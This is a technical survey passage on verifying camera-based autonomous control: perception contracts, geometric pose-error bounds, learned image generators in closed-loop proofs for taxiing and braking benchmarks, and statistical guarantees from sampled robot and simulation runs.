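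A reconstructed scene also lacks part of the original advantage, because software has fitted the scene to photographs. The bounds cover every image the renderer can produce from the reconstruction, but these images may differ from what a camera would record at the real place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of such scene models an open question.

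### Bounding only what perception reports

Many systems first estimate a few quantities from the image and then act on them. The proof can then leave out the images and rely on a *perception contract*, a limit on how far the estimates may be from the true values. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh et al., 2022) develops a closely related idea.

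Take again the aircraft that halves its sideways offset at every step. It is now *p* metres to the right of the centre line, but it has to steer by the offset $\hat p$ that its perception network reports:

$$p' = p - \tfrac12\,\hat p$$

The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. One way to find a contract is to work backward from this requirement. The next offset lies between −5 and 5 exactly when

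$$2p - 10 \;\le\; \hat p \;\le\; 2p + 10.$$

When the aircraft is on the centre line, any report between −10 and 10 metres is therefore safe. When it is 5 metres to the right, any report between 0 and 20 metres is safe, so a large overestimate does no harm, but a report of −1 would send the aircraft out of bounds.

This contract is enough for the proof, because an aircraft that starts within 5 metres stays within 5 metres at every step. A stricter contract gives a tighter bound. If the error never exceeds 1 metre, an aircraft that starts 5 metres off is within 3 metres after one step and within 2 metres after two, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 1 metre. The size of the perception network does not affect these results.

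Someone still has to show that the network satisfies the contract. The usual way is to run it on images with known offsets and check whether its estimates fall within the allowed range. A designer can also derive the contract from such data by fitting a band around the recorded errors, and then try to prove safety for that band. If the band is too wide for the proof, the designer can improve the network or restrict the contract to a narrower range of conditions. In either case, the proof shows that the contract implies safety, but the evidence that the network satisfies the contract is empirical, so a new image may produce a larger error than any in the data.

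Santa Cruz and Shoukry make this objection to the abstractions of Hsieh and colleagues. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry extend the objection to later perception contracts, including those built with conformal prediction, and call the contracts' guarantees probabilistic.

### Deriving the error bound from geometry

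For a flat target of known shape, such as a traffic sign, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry derive the error bound from a camera model instead. They generate ideal images of the target with the pinhole equations, train a network to estimate the camera's pose from them, and then test it on a regular grid of poses. The error at any pose, on the grid or between its points, is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{bound}} = (\eta + \delta)(L_1 L_2 + 1) + \varepsilon$$

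where ε is the largest error on the grid, η the grid spacing, and δ the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. *L*₁ and *L*₂ limit how fast the image can change with the pose and how fast the estimate can change with the image. If ε is 0.05, η + δ is 0.01 and *L*₁*L*₂ is 20, the bound is 0.26, and four-fifths of it comes from the gaps between test poses. Closing these gaps is expensive because a pose has six dimensions, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of test images by 64.

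Without training a network, Ladner and colleagues divide the possible poses into boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the target could light up from each box. When an image arrives, they discard every box that is inconsistent with it, then use the positions of the target's corners to shrink the remaining boxes. In 100 simulated landing images for each of three kinds of runway marking, the true pose was always in the remaining boxes. On average these boxes filled between 0.16 and 0.64 percent of the space of possible poses, and computing them took 2 to 3 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the speed used in the NNLander-VeriF experiment, an aircraft travels at least 50 metres in that time. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster implementation to bring the computation closer to real time.

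They also tested the method on 138 real images of a vehicle sign, taken with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness and so picks out edges well. The computed set contained the true pose for every image. It filled 5.5 percent of the pose space for raw images and 1.2 percent after simple noise removal.

### Light, clutter and unknown objects

The pinhole equations determine where a point appears but not how bright it is, so they don't describe the effects of low sun, wet asphalt or a worn line. Estornell and colleagues' framework allows changes in brightness and contrast across a layer, but their experiments vary only positions and angles.

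Ladner and colleagues allow for such effects with a noise budget, a maximum number of wrong pixels. For the real images, they set it to 1 percent of the image, or 3,072 pixels, based on what they observed. The bound on the pose therefore depends on an empirical number, as a perception contract does. A patch of glare 56 pixels square would exceed the budget. The method also assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges, which snow on a runway marking could easily do.

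Clutter causes a similar problem, since a skid mark can look like part of a line. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry first detect the target and filter out its surroundings. Their error bound applies only if the target is fully visible and the filtered image differs from the ideal one by at most a set number of pixels. Akinwande and colleagues consider formal models of perception either too limited to capture the variation in real images or too hard to verify in closed loop.

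One argument for geometric models is that certification matters most where the geometry is known. Runway markings follow an international standard, and traffic signs have fixed shapes. Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose landing because it is an important, geometric problem. Geng and colleagues, who use a learned image model, agree that geometry-based methods work well for runway landing and lane keeping, but say these methods struggle in less structured surroundings.

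This reply is convincing for locating a vehicle relative to standard markings, provided that someone monitors whether the markings are visible. It doesn't extend to obstacles, because a landing system may estimate its position to within a metre and still have no model of a truck that has strayed onto the runway. It also doesn't extend to tasks without standard markings, such as sorting household objects with a robot arm.

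## Proof with a learned image generator in place of the camera

When nobody can write down a scene's geometry, a neural network can learn from example images what the camera records in each state. Sydney Katz and colleagues proposed verifying the controller on such a network's output and tried this on an aircraft that taxis by camera.

Their generator *G* produces an image from the state *s* and a *latent* *z*, a few extra numbers that account for differences between images of the same state. The controller *C* reads images, so it can take the generator's output directly, and the two form a single network:

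$$h(s, z) = C\big(G(s, z)\big)$$

For the taxiing aircraft, this joined network has four inputs: the sideways offset, the heading error and two latents. The 128 pixels are an inner layer. Ranges for the four inputs define the runway images, so nobody has to describe them pixel by pixel, and a verifier built for controllers with few inputs can check the whole network.

### Training a generator that a verifier can handle

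The training images came from a flight simulator, with the camera on the right wing of a Cessna. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 positions along one 200-metre stretch of runway, with offsets of up to 11 metres and heading errors of up to 30 degrees, and reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

The image generator is one of two networks in a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). The other network learns to classify images as real or generated, while the generator learns to produce images that the other classifies as real. During training, each latent takes random values between −1 and 1. The state doesn't include the aircraft's position along the runway, so the latents have to account for whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

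The resulting generator used convolutional layers, which most verifiers at the time could not process. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU nodes, to reproduce its images. They also tried training the small network adversarially from the start, but it mostly produced images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would have covered few images in which a dash was visible.

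### From four inputs to a whole taxi run

The proof divides the range of offsets and heading errors into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search finds the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any allowed latent. The next state then follows from the aircraft's physics:

$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\varphi$$

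Here *p* is the offset, *θ* the heading error, *φ* the steering angle, *v* the taxi speed (5 m/s), *L* the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and Δ*t* the time step. Both right-hand sides increase with *p*, *θ* and *φ* over the relevant range, so evaluating them at the smallest and then the largest values gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Each cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a possible successor.

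Once every cell has its list of successors, the remaining steps don't use the neural networks. To find the safe starting cells, Katz and colleagues mark every cell that extends more than 10 metres from the centre line, where the runway ends. They then mark each cell that has a marked successor, and repeat this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. This proved safety for every offset on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway, for which the result is inconclusive, lie near its edges and have the aircraft pointing outward, probably with too little time to turn.

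A forward pass shows where the aircraft ends up. It starts with all the cells on the runway whose heading error is below 10 degrees, and replaces them at each step with their successors. After 16 seconds of taxiing, the set stopped changing and contained only cells near the centre line with small heading errors. The successors of these cells all lie within the set, so the aircraft never leaves it. When Cai and colleagues re-ran the method, the set took 22 seconds to stop changing.

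### Composing and unrolling

This procedure loses precision twice at every step. It bounds the steering angle separately from the state, which discards the information about which correction goes with which offset. It then rounds the result up to whole cells.

Cai and colleagues address the first loss by *composition*. They attach the physics to the joined network, so that the verifier bounds the next state instead of the steering angle. In the earlier example of an aircraft that halves its offset at every step, the verifier would bound *p* − ½*p* as one expression and find the true range. For the taxiing aircraft, their first attempt failed because the verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the angle's tangent became infinite. They then switched to an exact analysis of the network and approximated the physics by linear functions plus an error term.

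*Unrolling* reduces the second loss. It chains several copies of the generator, the controller and the physics into one large network, and rounds to cells only at the end. In a test from a single starting cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps, composition alone found 40, and composition with two-step unrolling found 25. For the full taxi run, the final sets contained 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively.

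The extra precision mattered most when the task left less margin for error. On a grid with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. This method is much slower, however, because every unrolled step adds another copy of the networks and two more latents. The taxiing analysis took 51 hours with composition alone and 3,955 hours with two-step unrolling.

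Rounding causes far more error in the braking benchmark, where a cell measures 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s and the car barely moves in each step of a twentieth of a second. The slowest cell at the greatest distance covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds up to 0.3 m/s. Even with no braking command, a car in this cell stops within three steps, after rolling less than 3 centimetres. But in the first step, a car at 59.4 metres and 0.3 m/s rolls to 59.385 metres, just inside the neighbouring cell. The analysis must then allow for a car anywhere in that cell, as close as 58.8 metres and again at up to 0.3 m/s. This repeats at every step, so the computed set extends one cell further each time until it reaches the obstacle.

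As a result, one-step analysis verified none of the cells in the grayscale benchmark. Two-step unrolling verified 384 of the 10,000 cells and three-step unrolling verified 2,669, but longer chains took too long to analyze. Running the same controller at 10 instead of 20 images per second reduced the unresolved share from 38.7 to 7.4 percent, because the car travels further between roundings. Simulated runs crashed in 1.7 percent more cells with the slower controller, making it slightly less safe, so the unresolved share measures the weakness of the analysis rather than the quality of the policy.

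### Removing the latent

A latent also loosens the bounds. It widens the set of images for every state, and because it can take a new value at each step, the verifier has to allow for the worst possible sequence of values. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the latent in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, so their generator produces exactly one image per state. The comparison of bound-propagation methods described earlier comes from the revised version of this paper.

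Training minimizes a sum of two errors:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(\hat I_{ij} - I_{ij}\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\big\|^2$$

The first term compares the generated image *Î* with the real image *I*, both *H* by *W* pixels, pixel by pixel. The weights *w* are larger for pixels that matter more. The first version of the paper gave more weight to dark pixels, because the objects in the test scenes are darker than the background. The revised version weights pixels by their influence on the controller. The second term penalizes generated images that would make the controller respond differently than it would to the real ones. In the first version, adding this term reduced the 95th percentile of the deviation from the real closed loop across runs by 9 to 24 percent, depending on the task.

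In the revised paper, Geng and colleagues compared this generator to a GAN with latents, using the same verifier and starting sets. With this generator, the bounds on the margin by which runs meet the requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. The difference comes partly from covering fewer images and partly from greater accuracy. The controller's commands on this generator's images were 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to its commands on the original images than with the GAN.

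Covering fewer images does no harm if the state determines the image, as in a simulator that draws a cart and a pole on a blank background. On the taxiway, the state doesn't determine the image, because an aircraft with a given offset and heading may or may not have a centre-line dash in view. A generator without a latent input must produce the same image in both cases, and the average of the two minimises the squared error. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 with the dash and 0.5 without it, and both cases are equally common, the generator learns to output 0.7. The proof then covers a taxiway with a permanent faint dash, but neither of the two views that the camera records. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

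### A latent that someone can measure

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent but tie it to a physical quantity. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, this quantity is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated drives, each with the sun at a fixed altitude, and trained a generator, which they call a *stochastic world model*, to reproduce the images from the car's state and the sun's altitude.

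The state determines the layout of the image. The latent can only rescale and shift whole channels, which are the layers of an image or of the network's internal representation of it:

$$h \;\to\; \big(1 + \gamma(z)\big)\,h + \beta(z)$$

The generator applies this operation once just before its last convolution and once to the image itself. The sun can therefore change brightness and colour but can do little to move the obstacle in the image. This helps the verifier, because uncertainty about the lighting does not turn into uncertainty about where things are.

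The product of γ and *h* is the only operation in the generator that standard verifiers do not already handle. Akinwande and colleagues bound it above and below by linear functions of the two factors. If the scaling factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic alone bounds the product between 0.32 and 0.72. The linear bounds vary with the values of the factors. When both factors are at their midpoints, the true product is 0.5 and the linear bounds are 0.48 and 0.52.

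The colour generator has 28,591 parameters, against 3.86 million for the colour GAN that Cai and colleagues released. With that GAN, the verification problem did not fit into the memory of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The new generator is trained only on images, without the second term that Geng and colleagues use, so it does not have to be replaced when the controller changes.

### Backward from the obstacle

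Akinwande and colleagues also changed the verification procedure. They treat each cell only as a set of starting states and don't round to the grid afterwards. They first search a cell for crashes. Then they compute forward bounds from it, tune the free parameters of those bounds (such as the slope α in the ReLU relaxation), and split the cell if necessary. They usually split a cell into at most 36 pieces, but they split three grayscale cells into 144. Next they try an unrolled analysis like that of Cai and colleagues, and finally a backward analysis.

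With the backward analysis, the forward analysis doesn't have to follow every run to its end. Suppose the forward bounds show that, at some step, the car is at least 10 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 7 m/s. By the car's physics, it stops within 9.9 metres from that speed even if the policy never brakes again, so no later image can cause a crash and the proof is finished. Forward analysis alone would need up to 56 more steps, each with looser bounds than the last. The backward analysis of Akinwande and colleagues also takes the policy's commands into account, so it can prove that some states are safe even though the car still has to brake.

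The table compares the results for the 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark, with the policy acting 20 times a second.

| Images | Generator | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | GAN | Unrolling, up to three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale | Same GAN | Combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Stochastic world model | Combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

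The combined procedure took less than 10 GPU-hours for the 2,669 grayscale cells that Cai and colleagues had verified, and about 1,030 for those they had left unresolved. The totals in the last column are only roughly comparable, because Cai and colleagues added up times from machines of different speeds, and the 374 hours in their appendix are for the 10-images-per-second version.

The procedure had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells. On the grayscale version, the first 80 percent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20 percent took 880. Akinwande and colleagues expect a complete colour run to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if it follows the same pattern. They also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which is easier to verify, so the colour result is for a modified controller.

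Backward analysis accounts for 3,774 of the 6,536 verified grayscale cells, including the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had already verified. Of the 3,867 newly verified cells, forward analysis settled 2,208, backward analysis 1,105, and tuning and splitting 551. On the colour version, backward analysis settled 4,216 of the 4,677 verified cells. The unrolled analysis, the main advance in the earlier work, settled only three grayscale cells and no colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why.

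A falsified cell contains at least one starting state that leads to a crash, but it may also contain safe ones. The falsified cells make up 35 percent of the state space. Many of the crashes are unavoidable, because the car would crash from about 32 percent of the state space even if it braked fully from the first moment.

Before there was a complete proof, Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 random simulations in each cell and found crashes in 3,463 cells. The full analysis added one more cell, so random testing had sorted the cells almost perfectly in this small benchmark. The extra computation ruled out rare crashes in the other 6,536 cells, at least for the images this generator produces.

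### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

The main objection to all this work is that the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include every image the camera could record.

Katz and colleagues measure this with recall, the share of training images that the generator can match within a chosen distance. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white, or to an error of about 0.09 in each of the 128 pixels. Recall was correctly lower for the generator that drew mostly gaps between dashes than for the better one. The better generator's worst match, for a state near the limit of the sampled range, had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

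Recall helps in choosing between generators, but it does not show that the proof covers real images. It is measured on images from the generator's own training set, all of which show the same 200 metres of runway. The distance from a real image to the nearest generated one is also almost never zero, so strictly speaking the real images lie outside the set that the proof covers. If every real image were within distance *r* of a generated one, a proof could include them by allowing any change of up to size *r* to each generated image. Katz and colleagues leave this combination of generated variation and pixel noise to future work. They instead compared simulator runs from nine starting positions, which looked similar with real and generated images.

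Akinwande and colleagues instead score generators on held-out images. The table shows the root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, and the structural similarity. Structural similarity measures how well the generated image preserves the structure of the scene, and is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
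| Taxiing | Small network trained to copy a GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison was tilted towards the older generator, which had seen the held-out images during training, but it still scored worse. The braking comparison is less fair, because the colour world model received the sun's altitude for each image while the GANs used the middle of their latent range, and because nobody outside the original team knows which images the GANs were trained on. The complete grayscale result is also far from a proof about the benchmark's own camera, because it uses the GAN with a structural similarity of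 0.449. Even the more faithful world models have a typical pixel error of 12 percent of the brightness range in colour and 17 percent in grayscale.

These scores are averages, but a proof depends on the generator's worst case. A generator that reproduces the scene well in most states but omits the obstacle in a few could still score well. The held-out images also all come from simulators, so the scores do not show how closely a generator matches a real camera.

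Physical latents address a different weakness, which is that the range of a learned latent has no clear meaning. An engineer cannot tell whether a proof for latents between −0.8 and 0.8 covers a winter afternoon. If the proof instead covers sun altitudes between 0 and 90 degrees, anyone can compare that range with the intended conditions of use, which makes the claim much easier to check. The proof still does not show that the generated winter afternoon looks right. It also leaves out any variation that the state and the named latents do not describe. If two images with the same state and sun altitude differ because of rain or a passing shadow, the generator can only produce a single compromise between them, just as a generator without a latent does.

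### How exact the exact proofs are

The proofs hold for all images the generator can produce within a stated latent range, which can be much narrower than the range used in training. When Katz and colleagues examined their first verification results, they found that latents near the limits often gave images with artefacts. They reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which excludes 36 percent of the latent values used in training. The change is reasonable, because a controller need not be safe on images that no camera would record, and recall barely fell. But they changed the set of images after seeing how the verification went.

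The braking benchmark covers a much narrower range of latents. In training, the grayscale generator's four latents follow a standard normal distribution, but Cai and colleagues verified the system only for latents within ±0.01. All four fall within that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proof covers little more than one image per distance. The complete result of Akinwande and colleagues for the same generator has the same limit. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges would need more scalable methods.

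The physical models of the aircraft and the car are also idealized, because they include no disturbances such as a gust of wind or a sloping road.

Rounding errors are a smaller concern, but they leave more doubt about verified cells than about falsified ones. Akinwande and colleagues replay every crash they find in higher-precision arithmetic before they count a cell as falsified. For a verified cell, they compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and use 64-bit arithmetic only for the final comparisons. They record where the two precisions disagree, which can reveal an error but cannot rule one out.

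## Guarantees from sampled runs

Testers can bound how often a braking policy fails by repeatedly driving a real car toward a real obstacle and recording whether it stops in time. They don't need lens equations, an image generator, or any knowledge of the network, the hardware or the physics. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the confidence and tightness of such a bound don't depend on the dimension of the observation. A taxiing controller that reads 128 pixels and a robot policy with billions of weights therefore need the same number of runs to support the same claim. This is the strongest argument for sampling, because almost every proof method described so far slows down or loses precision as the image or the network grows.

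### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction *p* of runs. Then *N* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is greater than ε, the probability of such a clean record is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. A tester who sees a clean record can therefore claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε, provided that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

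Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. A run of the braking car lasts at most 12 seconds, so this is at most about an hour of driving. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million such runs, which at 12 seconds each is more than a year of continuous driving. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure rate bound. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence in the 1 percent claim raises the number of runs only from 299 to 688.

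Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 random simulations in each of the braking benchmark's 10,000 cells. If none of a cell's simulations crashed, then with 95 percent confidence its crash rate is at most 0.06 percent, or 0.24 percent if the bound must hold for all cells at once. This testing missed a crash in only one cell, which is compatible with these bounds because the starting states that lead to the crash may fill only a tiny part of that cell.

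Insisting on a clean record also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than the 1 percent claim requires, but it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, allows for failures. If *k* of *N* runs fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of ε that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

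The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures when the true rate is ε. A higher rate would make so few failures less likely. For *k* = 0 the equation reduces to the clean-record bound. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 percent, a tester needs 473 runs if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are. The policy that fails once in 1,000 runs passes the 473-run test 92 percent of the time. But the tester has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance.

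Robotics experiments are usually much smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, for which the two-sided 95 percent interval for the success rate starts at 83.2 percent. A robot that succeeds in every trial of a typical experiment could therefore still fail one time in six.

### Letting the data choose the margin

So far the tester has fixed the pass mark before the test. The *scenario approach* lets the runs determine it. An engineer chooses *d* numbers that minimise a cost, subject to one constraint from each of *N* sampled runs. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025), O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos review the main result. Let *V* be the probability that a new run violates its constraint. If the cost and the constraints are convex in the chosen numbers, then

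$$\Pr(V \le \varepsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

When only one number is chosen, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for a record with no failures. Suppose the tester records how close the car came to the obstacle in each of 299 runs, and the smallest distance is 1.4 metres. The tester can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of future runs will come closer than 1.4 metres. The tester does not need to have picked that distance beforehand. If the tester ignores the *r* closest runs, the margin is larger and the sum runs up to *r*, as in the Clopper-Pearson bound. O'Sullivan and colleagues use this version to recover the guarantee of conformal prediction, which bounds a new error using errors on held-out data.

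The same theorem gives a simple reachable set, the smallest rectangle around the sampled distances and speeds at a given step. The rectangle has four adjustable numbers, the two ends of each range, so about 770 runs are enough to claim that it contains at least 99 percent of future runs at that step.

The theorem is not suited to tuning the policy itself, because a network's weights don't enter the constraints in a convex way and there are far too many of them. Once *d* exceeds *N*, the sum equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

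### Reachable sets from simulated runs

A rectangle that contains 99 percent of runs may exclude the dangerous ones. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, aim to approximate the full reachable set. They sample starting states, disturbances and unknown parameters, simulate a run for each combination, and take the convex hull of the resulting states at each step, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

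Simulating whole runs avoids some of step-by-step analysis's overestimation of reachable states. In one of Lew and Pavone's examples, a state starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by the same unknown constant, either 1 or 2. After two steps the state is 1 or 4. An analysis that lets the constant change between steps also includes 2, which no run can reach at that step. Simulated runs can similarly keep the lighting fixed from one image to the next.

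Lew and Pavone prove that the convex hull of the sampled states converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows, provided that sampling has some chance of reaching every part of that set. With finitely many samples, the sampled hull can be too small but never too large, because every sampled state is reachable. It may therefore miss unsafe states that the system can reach, and the theorem doesn't bound how much is missing after, say, 1,000 runs.

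Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, add a margin of width ρ around the hull and prove a bound for a finite number of samples. They have to assume that the system is smooth in a specific sense. Two runs whose inputs differ by some distance must end at most *L* times that distance apart, where *L* is known as a Lipschitz constant. They also assume that the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the input set. The padded hull of *M* samples then contains every reachable state with probability at least 1 − δ, where

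$$\delta = D\,(1-\Lambda)^M.$$

*D* is the number of balls of radius ρ/(2*L*) needed to cover the edge of the input set, and Λ is a lower bound on the probability that one sample lands in a given ball. The probability that all *M* samples miss a particular ball is at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so the probability that at least one ball stays empty is at most *D*(1 − Λ)ᴹ. If no ball is empty, every input on the edge is within ρ/*L* of a sample, and its run ends within ρ of where that sample's simulated run ends.

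This guarantee covers every run, but the number of samples now depends on the dimension of the input. We can see how fast it grows from a cruder version of the argument, which covers the whole input set with small cubes. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the required precision means using cubes with sides of 0.1. With two inputs there are 100 cubes, and 757 uniform samples leave none empty with 95 percent confidence. With six inputs there are a million cubes, and the number of samples rises to almost 17 million. If *L* is ten times as large, each side has to be a tenth as long, which multiplies the number of cubes by 100 with two inputs and by a million with six.

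The inputs here are the quantities that vary between runs. A simulated car with an uncertain distance, speed and sun altitude has three inputs, regardless of how many pixels its camera has. For a real camera, nobody can list all the inputs. The Lipschitz constant *L* is also hard to find. Lew and Pavone write that precise Lipschitz constants are rarely available when a controller relies on learned models, and that efficient estimates based on samples may be too low. Some policies have no finite *L*. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on a tiny difference in the image, two nearly identical starts can end far apart. The convex hull of these runs also contains the obstacle between them, even if every run is safe. For such a policy, counting crashes is more useful than computing a reachable set.

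### Bounds for robot policies on hardware

Vincent and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The arm was controlled by a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In training, the table held no other objects. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were all other colours. The lower bounds on its success rate, at 95 percent confidence, were 3.5 and 64.1 percent respectively. A user who requires a 60 percent success rate could accept the second setting, though a failure rate of more than a third would still be consistent with the bound.

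These bounds are slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson bounds, which are conservative because the number of successes can only change in whole steps. Vincent and colleagues smooth out the steps by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count. No other lower bound with the same guaranteed confidence underestimates the success rate by less on average, but two testers with identical results will report slightly different bounds. Even with this method, the average shortfall at 50 runs can be as large as 11.8 percentage points.

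They also checked the method in simulation, where the true success rate is easier to measure. In five manipulation tasks, they changed the colour of an object or its surroundings and computed 100 bounds per task, each from 40 runs. Depending on the task, between 90 and 97 of the bounds held, close to the expected 95. The raw success rate from 40 runs was too optimistic about half the time. The new colours sharply reduced the policy's success rate in two tasks and made little difference in the other three, for no obvious reason. For graded scores, a related method bounds the whole distribution of outcomes, which shows when a policy scores well on average but occasionally does very badly.

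### Using a simulator to save real trials

Simulated runs are cheap, but a bound computed from them alone holds for the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator with a small number of paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same task in reality and in simulation. If *f* is a simulated score and *Y* the real score in the same setting, the simplest form of their estimate is

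$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(Y_j - f_j).$$

The first term averages *N* extra simulations, and the second averages the error over *n* pairs. If the simulated average is 0.80 and real scores are 0.10 lower on average, the estimate is 0.70. A biased simulator therefore doesn't bias the estimate. The simulator helps only if the errors vary less than the real scores do, because adding simulations doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the average error.

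In the first experiment, a diffusion policy trained only on picking up a tomato had to handle about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the 90 percent interval for its average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. By the paper's measure of savings, matching the narrower interval without a simulator would have taken over 25 percent more hardware effort than the combined method. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For π₀, a large pretrained robot policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulator saved over 20 percent of the trials. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing.

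The theorem of Badithela and colleagues assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, they came from a separate collection of more than 2,000 digital models, from which the team removed types without a real counterpart. The guarantee for these experiments is therefore weaker than the theorem's. If the remaining models are easier to grasp than the real objects, the estimate is too high, and this error cannot be detected from the paired trials because they involve only the real objects and their digital copies.

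### Runs that are not independent

All the counts above assume that each run is drawn independently from the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that breaks this assumption by continuing through sunset, so later runs take place in different light. *Physical AI* warns that trials may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

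Dependence between runs can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose a team collects 299 clean runs in ten sessions, and the main cause of failure is dust on the lens, which is either there for a whole session or not at all. The team has then checked for dust only ten times. Ten clean sessions rule out only rates of dusty sessions above 26 percent, while 299 independent runs would rule out rates above 1 percent. The frames within a run are even more closely related, so 238 images from one drive count as one trial.

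Vincent and colleagues recommend writing a test plan before the first run, including a rule for sampling the starting conditions. If sessions differ, testers can draw new conditions for each run or treat a whole session as one trial. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested each towel-folding policy 50 times, using five starting arrangements ten times each. The results are good evidence about those five arrangements but much weaker evidence about others.

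### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1 percent of runs. A tester accepts it if there are no failures after 299 runs. Otherwise, the tester continues to 473 runs and accepts it if there is at most one failure in total. If there are more, the tester continues to 628 runs and accepts it if there are at most two. Each test alone has a 5 percent chance of accepting the policy. A tester who uses all three this way has a 9.3 percent chance of accepting it, and further checks would raise that figure.

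One remedy treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the policy fails in at least 1 percent of runs. The odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1 percent and against the tester if it is higher, so the tester cannot expect to gain if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. A tester who reaches 20 units can therefore stop and reject the claim with 95 percent confidence.

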